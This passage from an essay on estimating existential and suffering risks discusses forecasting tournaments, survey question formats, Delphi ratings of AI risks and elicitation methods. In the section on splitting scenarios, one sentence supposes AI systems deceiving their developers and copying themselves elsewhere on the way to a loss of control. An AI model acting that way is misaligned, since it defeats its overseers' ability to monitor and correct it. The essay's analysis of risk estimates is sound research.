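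S-risks may also get low priority because people believe they are very improbable. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. The *Beginner's guide* gives some general reasons to think s-risks are improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. It says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Daniel, however, argued that s-risks in general were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

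These estimates may refer to different outcomes. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite possible that a large future will contain far more suffering than Earth has ever seen, because so many more beings will exist, but very unlikely that it will be worse than no future. Rozas (2023), reviewing *Avoiding the Worst*, points out that if an s-risk is defined as any future with an astronomical total of suffering, a galaxy full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort, would count as one. If a researcher asked the public how likely s-risks are, the answers would depend mostly on which outcome people had in mind.

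A low estimate may also come from wishful thinking, in which case it isn't a rival explanation. To check, researchers could ask people separately how likely it is that vast numbers of artificial minds will exist, that these minds will be able to suffer if they exist, and that their lives will be mostly bad if they can suffer. Multiplying a person's three answers gives an implied probability for one kind of s-risk. Someone whose direct estimate of that s-risk is far lower than this product may be thinking wishfully, though she may also have overestimated one of the steps.

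People may also see nothing useful to do about s-risks. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities to reduce them than to work on its top problems. Even AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what their designers intend, may not help. The *Beginner's guide* warns that aligned AI would also obey a malevolent ruler, and that almost aligned systems are the ones at risk of a near miss. When an interviewer asked Baumann what anyone could do, his first answer was more research. Someone who accepted everything Althaus and Gloor say about the scale of s-risks could still reasonably work on something else until that research produces results. But there may be few known opportunities because fewer than 50 people have been looking for them.

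The headcount also leaves out people who reduce s-risks without meaning to. For example, people who work against political polarisation might make destructive conflicts less likely.

### Whether AI systems could suffer

Many s-risk scenarios involve artificial minds, so people who doubt that such minds can suffer have a good reason to dismiss these scenarios. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) measured how common this doubt is by surveying 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems with subjective experience. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The table gives the median probabilities.

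| AI systems with subjective experience | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Exist now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The typical respondent, among both researchers and the public, thinks AI will probably have experiences this century. Doubt about this therefore can't be the main reason most people ignore s-risks, though it may be for a minority. The mean probability that AI will never have experiences was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public, well above the medians, so some people must have given very high figures.

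However, a system could meet the definition without being able to suffer, for example if it perceived colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain. Even systems with feelings might have mostly good ones. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 experts in fields including digital minds, AI and philosophy. Their median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, but they were divided over whether the minds' overall welfare would be positive or negative. The survey may have attracted too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

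Dreksler and colleagues also asked how far society should protect AI systems that do have subjective experience. Support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Both groups were split over whether the welfare of such systems deserves protection for its own sake. The question assumed that these systems have experiences, so doubt about that can't explain why many people care relatively little about them. Althaus and Gloor's point about weak empathy for unusual minds would predict this result, although some respondents may have a considered view that artificial minds matter less.

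When people think about conscious AI, they may think mainly of danger to themselves. 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Large majorities wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place, but the question's wording left it unclear whether these would protect people or the AI systems.

Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. Suppose a company runs a billion systems, and there is a 40% chance that all of them can suffer and a 60% chance that none can. Someone who multiplies numbers by probabilities would count this as 400 million beings that can suffer, while someone with a 67% threshold would count it as zero. Waiting might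 not settle the matter, since both groups put the chance that we could tell whether a system had subjective experience at only 60%.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities on purpose

A threshold of 67% is very high. Philosophers who discuss ignoring improbable outcomes usually have in mind a threshold of around one in a million or less. A rule of ignoring outcomes that improbable is quite different from probability neglect, which leads people to give improbable horrors too much weight. Someone who follows the rule takes a 10% chance of torture fully into account but gives a one-in-a-million chance no weight.

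The argument for the rule comes from Pascal's mugging, a problem the Center for Reducing Suffering describes. A stranger asks for $100 and promises to return tomorrow with an infinite sum. If there is any chance he is telling the truth, the expected gain from paying him is infinite. An s-risk version works with finite numbers. Suppose the stranger threatens to torture 10^20 digital minds unless he gets the $100, and you think there is one chance in 10^15 that he can and will. The expected number of victims is 100,000, so the $100 seems worth paying. If you are more sceptical, he can name a larger number.

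If expected value is all that matters, any s-risk with a probability above zero becomes the top priority as long as it would be bad enough, and whoever describes the largest harm decides what everyone else should do. Rozas calls this the problem of fanaticism. He thinks Baumann's reasoning leads to this conclusion, which most people find very hard to accept, but he also thinks nobody has yet found a good alternative.

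Discounting tiny probabilities also has problems. Any cut-off is arbitrary, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, and a trivial piece of evidence could reverse a major decision by moving a probability across it. If the cut-off is one in a million, a harm counts in full at a probability of 1.01 in a million but not at all at 0.99 in a million.

The result also depends on how people divide up the risks. If ten independent routes lead to the same terrible outcome, each with a chance of one in 2 million, anyone who considers them one at a time will ignore all ten. But their combined chance is about five in a million, which is above the threshold. Applying the rule only to combined probabilities seems to solve this, but someone then has to decide which risks to combine. If they combine all very bad outcomes, the total will almost always be above the threshold and the rule will exclude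 hardly anything.

Most researchers who work on s-risks reply that these risks are probable enough to pass the rule, rather than rejecting the rule itself. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than 0.001, a thousand times one in a million. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks would come from things that have already caused suffering on a large scale, such as cruelty, indifference and natural selection, combined with better technology and a much larger population. Daniel adds that concern about s-risks draws on scientific theories and evidence, whereas Pascal had no good reason to think one kind of hell more probable than its rivals.

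This argument is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses s-risks as science fiction, but the figure of 0.001 is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Baumann sees a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascal's mugging, and he favours a moderate focus on worst cases rather than an exclusive one.

The reply also leaves open which probability the rule should apply to. If an s-risk has a 0.1% chance of happening, and one person's career can reduce that chance by one ten-thousandth of its size, the probability that her work makes the difference is one in 10 million. If the threshold of one in a million applies to the effects of her own actions, she should ignore s-risks, and by the same reasoning she probably shouldn't vote in a large national election. But 10,000 people like her would eliminate the risk if their effects added up, and under the rule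 none of them would try.

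## Forecasting tournaments and the effect of question format

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey who put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% had not had their forecasting skill measured. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about the same danger. It offered them money for good forecasts and good arguments, and gave them four months to persuade each other. It also asked members of the public for estimates in two formats, and the answers differed between formats by a factor of more than half a million.

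### The tournament and its medians

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). From June to October 2022, they answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some covering the next two years and others extending as far as 2100. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the design. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams on an online platform, where they could read each other's reasons, argue and revise their forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

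For short-range questions, the institute paid for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule gives forecasters little incentive to report small probabilities accurately. Someone who believes the chance is 0.38% but reports 3% adds only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to an expected penalty that can run from 0 to 1.

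Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work for questions about extinction by 2100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. The institute therefore asked participants for their own estimates without rewarding accuracy, and separately paid them for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The medians below are the unrewarded estimates. For AI and nuclear war, the expert medians come from specialists in that subject.

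| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters and specialists as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. AI specialists were therefore not unusual in giving their own subject a much higher chance of ending humanity than superforecasters did.

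Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians differed between the two groups. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding anyone who answered zero. Most of the 29 AI specialists gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. When answers are this scattered, any single figure depends heavily on how they are combined. If three people answer 0.0001%, 0.4% and 30%, their median is 0.4%, their ordinary average is about 10%, and their geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.1%.

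Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, drawn from about 500 people who applied to spend months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts therefore probably already knew the case for worrying about extinction.

### Few minds changed

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to converge on good predictions, but they mostly didn't. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI specialists' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times as high.

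Even the specialists' fall from 6% to 3% may not be due to persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and departures alone can move a median. If five experts answer 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. But Karger doubts that dropouts distorted the final medians much, and mentions news about AI safety during those months as another possible cause.

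Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on figures from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants later complained that feedback could take more than a week, that others had written their notes hastily, and that their teams consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Better discussion might have led to more agreement, but probably not much more, since Karger also saw very little convergence when the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a more intensive collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about AI.

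Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest instead that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where events would not soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

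The overestimation is good evidence of a bias, because participants could have checked their beliefs about other people's views by reading what their teammates wrote. The contrast between short- and long-range forecasts is much weaker evidence. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AI extinction in the first year at 0.001%. One expects the annual risk to stay the same, and the other expects it to grow by 10% a year as AI improves. Their totals are nearly identical over two years, at 0.002% and 0.0021%, but over 78 years they are about 0.08% and 16%. A tiny difference in 2024 can therefore become a two-hundredfold difference by 2100 without either forecaster being biased.

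Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If understanding others is a sign of good judgement in general, this result supports the low estimates. But most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were low. So someone with a low estimate would have predicted the superforecasters' answers well without any special insight.

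### Percentages and "1 in X"

For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. When asked for percentages, they gave medians of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten events with their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk by filling in X in "1 in X".

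| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | The same chance as "1 in X" | Median "1 in X" after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two sets of answers can't both be what these people believe. Their percentages imply that human extinction this century is 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while their second answers imply that it is one-fiftieth as likely.

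The form of the number and the presence of examples both changed between the surveys, so nobody can tell which one caused the drop. An experiment to separate the two effects would randomly assign people to four groups, using either percentages or "1 in X", each with or without examples. The institute's comparison covers only two of those combinations. The same people also answered both surveys, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their earlier answer was wrong.

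There is some evidence that the examples mattered. When the institute ran the survey again without the most improbable ones, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. This looks like anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. But they may have taken the bottom item to mean "extremely unlikely", in which case their opinion stayed the same and only the number changed. Karger isn't sure which it was. Examples can also push estimates up. When he asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000.

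Asking for percentages probably affected the answers too. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will often type 1 or 2, because anything smaller needs a decimal point. Errors near zero are also asymmetric, since a person whose real belief is 0.1% can overshoot by several percentage points but undershoot by only a tenth of one. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* attributes part of the general overestimation of rare events to this asymmetry.

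Karger's favourite illustration is an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

People can also misread the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may take the bigger denominator for the bigger risk. A frightened respondent who made this mistake would write a very large X to express a very high risk. This mistake is unlikely to explain a median of 30 million, but it adds noise to a format that might otherwise seem more precise.

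These results don't show that either answer is right. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, as did Coleman and colleagues. But if the percentage format inflates answers, it will do so in every survey that uses it, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The tiny figures are no better supported, because people who write "1 in 15 million" after reading about newborn presidents have learned nothing new about nuclear war or AI.

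The change of format had little effect on the ratio of the AI median to the all-cause median, which was 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% in the second survey. These are ratios of medians, not of any individual's answers, so they are only suggestive. But people may be able to say roughly how one extinction risk compares with another even when they have no idea how likely either is. Surveys that ask the public to rank AI against nuclear war could then be informative even if the probabilities people give are close to meaningless.

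### Whether experts would move as well

In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. No such test appears to have been published since. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on these groups, because many of the experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

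That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed AI specialists' estimates by a thousandth of the factor by which it changed the public's, the specialists' estimates would still fall 600-fold, from 3% to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The same doubt applies to the AI Impacts figure, since those researchers also answered in percentages.

Psychologists had long known that very small probability estimates are unstable. Morris, writing with the institute, says that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Researchers who survey people about extinction have to ask them to think about it, so the question itself may raise the estimate they are trying to measure.

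Morris reports that some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.000001% chance, a government should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001% and be far more careful. This argument depends on a value judgement, because the same confusion could equally mean that a forecast of 0.001% is a thousand times too high. The institute wants to find out how well top forecasters can distinguish such small probabilities, partly by testing them in simulated worlds where researchers know the true values.

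### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

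Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

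Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
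| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong each time, which is some evidence that they had the better picture of AI progress. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture should, after the olympiad result alone, give the experts a probability of 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3), or 79%. Multiplying in the other three results as if they were independent would be a mistake, because all four depend on rapid improvement in language models.

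For climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI because they expect fast change in general, rather than because they understand technology better.

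A forecaster can also be right about the speed of AI progress but wrong about its danger. A superforecaster might give extremely capable AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and extinction a 0.76% chance if it does, which makes the overall risk 0.38%. If the olympiad result convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive, her estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the specialists' 3%. To reach 3%, she would also have to think extinction more likely once such AI arrives, and no benchmark score is direct evidence of that.

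The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, including the risk of extinction. This removes a popular argument for the low estimates, that superforecasters' track record makes their estimates more credible, but it doesn't support the high estimates either. The questions barely separated good forecasters from bad ones over such a short period, so the institute could have missed a real link.

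Longer-range records might be a better guide to whom to trust, but they are rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they didn't do better on every subject. Nuclear proliferation has a history that specialists can study, unlike AI extinction. The tournament's next batch of questions will settle in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

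### Dread, anchoring or different models

Nobody measured how frightened the participants were, so the evidence about dread is indirect. If a special dread of AI had inflated the specialists' estimates, the ratio of their estimates to the superforecasters' should be larger for AI than for nuclear war, but it is barely larger. However, nuclear specialists might dread nuclear war as much as AI specialists dread AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. An anxious temperament could explain this, but so could a considered view that civilisation is fragile, and Karger thinks the data can't separate the two.

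Anchoring is a poor explanation of the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists, because both groups answered in the same format and saw the same earlier estimates by other experts. It could explain the gap only if superforecasters resist anchors better, which they may, to some extent. Their median probability for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million, compared with the AI specialists' 1 in 5,000. Few people would write 1 in a million unless they were comfortable with very small probabilities.

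The explanation that the groups have different models of the world fits more of the evidence. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI specialists generally expected AI to reach various capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did, and thought very large economic growth more likely. The ratio between the groups' estimates also shrinks as the deadline moves further away, from 200 for extinction by 2030 to 37 by 2050 and 8 by 2100, as it should if they disagree partly about when AI becomes dangerous. Still, the specialists chose to take part, many had ties to a movement that worries about extinction, and the believers in AI risk misjudged what others thought, so their models may well be sincere but not the product of neutral inquiry.

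The format experiment raises a bigger problem than the dispute between the two groups. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths and the specialists' 3% to 240 million. An agency that ranks risks by expected deaths would take AI extinction very seriously at either figure, but would ignore it at 1 in 30 million, which amounts to about 270 expected deaths.

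## Elicitation methods and the evidence that they reduce distortion

Changing the question format lowered the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million. The size of the effect surprised even staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, but the experiment couldn't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Most methods for improving judgements of AI risk have the same problem. Researchers can show that a method changes answers by asking a question in two ways, but they need to know the right answer to show that the method improves accuracy. They can look up last month's oil price, but not the probability of extinction. They can still check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, although consistent answers can all be wrong.

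### Separate ratings in the 2026 Delphi study

The most direct remedy for probability neglect is to ask people separately how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how far action could reduce it (its tractability). Writing down a probability makes people consider it, but they can still ignore it when they set priorities. Many of Coleman and colleagues' participants seem to have done this, since their priorities had little to do with their own estimates of extinction.

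In a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field. The ratings covered the five years to late 2030. An expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage but might kill millions could record both beliefs, which a single rating of worry doesn't allow.

Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, followed by the centralisation of power and false information. Each of the 272 experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, but competition and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use rose from 20th by severity to 8th by concern.

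Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. One is that risks outside an expert's own field are salient to them, which would be a distortion. The other is that the severity scale omits something, in which case the list of concerns contains information the ratings missed. The gap could also arise because the two measures came from different groups of experts. Only 111 of the 272 experts named overreliance as one of their fields, so most of those who could choose it as a concern never rated its severity. The data are public, so someone could check whether the gap remains among those 111. If it does, the difference in raters can't explain it.

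The ranks also make some differences look larger than they are. The first and fifth risks by severity scored 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. If experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk, and only about twice that share picked even the most common concern.

Experts in the study also rated each risk again on the assumption that companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce it, which is close to asking about tractability. The average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Both fell by about 10 percentage points, but the first is a 44% reduction and the second is 58%. The study didn't specify what the efforts would consist of or cost, so these figures can't show where money would do the most good.

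Separate ratings can also mislead when a risk's worst outcomes are far bigger than its typical ones. Suppose risks C and D each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If C happens, it kills 2 million. If D happens, there is a 90% chance that it kills 2 million and a 10% chance that it kills 1 billion. Expected deaths are 20,000 for C and about 1 million for D, yet both would get the same rating on the Delphi study's scale, whose top level starts at a million deaths.

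*The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes a similar objection to forecasting tournaments, arguing that the probability of an extreme event is a poor guide to its expected size and that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks. It was a reply to *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), in which Tetlock, Lu and Mellers thought that yes-or-no probabilities could still be informative about such risks. These probabilities can be more informative if forecasters give them for several thresholds. A reader commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested doing this for extinction, which the 2022 tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. He guessed that many forecasters had been thinking of the deaths of 99% to 99.99% of people, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million alive.

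### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi study also let experts revise their ratings in October and November 2025, after seeing how others had answered in September and why. Anonymity should make experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and reading other people's reasons can show them that they misunderstood a definition. Someone who rated a risk highly because one vivid incident came to mind might also read about cases that point the other way.

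Seeing the group's answers can also pull people towards the middle without any new evidence, which would make a shared bias look like a consensus. The experts also saw AI-written summaries of each other's comments, so any slant in a summary could have reached all of them at once. When rating severity, they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, so the rounds evidently didn't force agreement.

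Saeri and colleagues couldn't score the experts for accuracy because the five-year period isn't over. They note that the ratings are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. But those estimates are opinions too, and a factor of ten is the difference between a 2% and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

### Comparisons and reference scales

Side-by-side comparison gives people something to judge a risk against. The people who offered similar insurance premiums for risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million had each seen only one of those risks. Another reader of Morris's post suggested using comparisons to check forecasts. If a forecaster puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the researcher would point out that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk and ask whether the forecaster believes that.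 The forecaster may then correct one of the numbers, though both could still be a thousand times too high.

How serious a risk looks also depends on what it is compared with. AI-assisted fraud looks minor next to nuclear war but serious next to bicycle theft. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) adds that people remember the first and last items in a list best, and recommends giving each policymaker the options in a different random order. This spreads the effect of order evenly across the items but doesn't remove it from any one person's judgement.

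*The Improbability Scale* proposes a fixed scale for comparing very small probabilities. It replaces a probability p with −log₁₀(p), so a certain event scores 0 and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, being dealt a royal flush in the next five cards scores 5.8, and winning the American Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 scores 2.4, and the AI specialists' scores 1.5. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million scores 7.5, between the royal flush and the jackpot.

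A scale like this should help people who answer 1% because they have no feel for smaller probabilities. But higher scores mean less danger, which some readers will get backwards. Scores of 1.5 and 2.4 also look close, although one probability is eight times the other. The familiar events may act as anchors too, as they seem to have done in the "1 in X" survey. Morris's reader proposed avoiding anchors by first asking people whether a chance is in the tenths, hundredths or thousandths, then asking for a more exact figure. The smallest and largest options could still influence their answers.

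*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* found that forecasts of geopolitical events were more accurate when the response scale allowed finer distinctions. Davies and Roy-Stang cite experiments in which showing people graphs, or letting them draw samples from a distribution, led them to make better use of known base rates. We can't infer much from either finding about one-in-a-million events or about extinction, which has no base rate. Simulated worlds with known probabilities could give forecasters practice at estimating probabilities below 1% as well as test them, as Karger and colleagues propose.

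### Splitting a scenario

Analysts can split a scenario into alternative causes and add their probabilities, or split it into successive steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Both methods make people think about parts of the problem they might otherwise skip, but adding tends to raise the final estimate and multiplying tends to lower it.

People usually judge an event more probable when its possible causes are listed separately. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect in 1994. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", though the two mean the same. Part of the increase may be a correction, because people asked about a broad category forget some of what it contains. For this reason, Davies and Roy-Stang recommend listing more possibilities than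 first come to mind, as a remedy for availability bias. But people also tend to give every item on a list at least a small round probability. Someone who never answers below 1% will give twenty independent causes a combined probability of at least 18%, even if she believes they are much less likely than that.

The Delphi study's results could mislead in this way. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, since an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

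Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a scenario can make the estimate too low. If a story about loss of control has seven steps and someone gives each a 70% chance, the product is 8%. But the probability of each later step should assume that the earlier ones have happened, and the next step is more likely once AI systems have deceived their developers and copied themselves elsewhere. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one 90%, the product is 37%. People find it hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough to make this adjustment. The product also leaves out every other route to the same outcome, and it shrinks each time someone adds another step to the story.

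*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) compared the accuracy of direct forecasts and forecasts split into parts. People forecast events in politics, business and sport directly, then answered questions about the parts, and the researchers combined those answers using four formulas. One formula gave answers that were too extreme. The others seemed to work better on difficult questions and with people who knew the subject. Since everyone made the direct forecast first, some of the benefit could come from having thought about the question twice. Predicting what an opponent will do is also a far more familiar task than predicting AI extinction. The same reader who wanted more thresholds guessed that splitting would make estimates of extinction much lower. He may well be right, but lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

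### When the argument could be wrong

A forecaster who multiplies steps or works from a model can end up with a very small number, and the number is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

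A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

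An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. They separate errors of theory, modelling and calculation because an analyst can get the arithmetic right and still use the wrong model.

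Ord and colleagues argue that flawed reasoning behind a very low risk estimate is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher. The same logic lowers estimates close to 100%. For example, if someone is 60% sure of an argument that AI is 95% likely to cause extinction, and would otherwise put the chance at 5%, their estimate should be 59%.

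The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it needs no experiment to support it, but its inputs do need support. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of losing control of a particular AI system at one in a million, and there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed. If the fallback probability, P(X given not-A), is 1%, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000. If the fallback is 1 in 10,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 170,000. The formula does not determine which fallback is right, and a frightened person and a calm one will choose differently. The formula is a good defence against false precision, but dread can still easily distort the result by influencing the choice of fallback.

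### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Ordinary rewards for accuracy don't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect them. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. The method is mainly meant to discourage careless answers and answers given to make a point. It should also discourage a forecaster from reporting a fear that she doesn't expect others to share.

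In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to predict ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, one competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that a lottery would decide the prizes. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, where lower is better.

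| What decided the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

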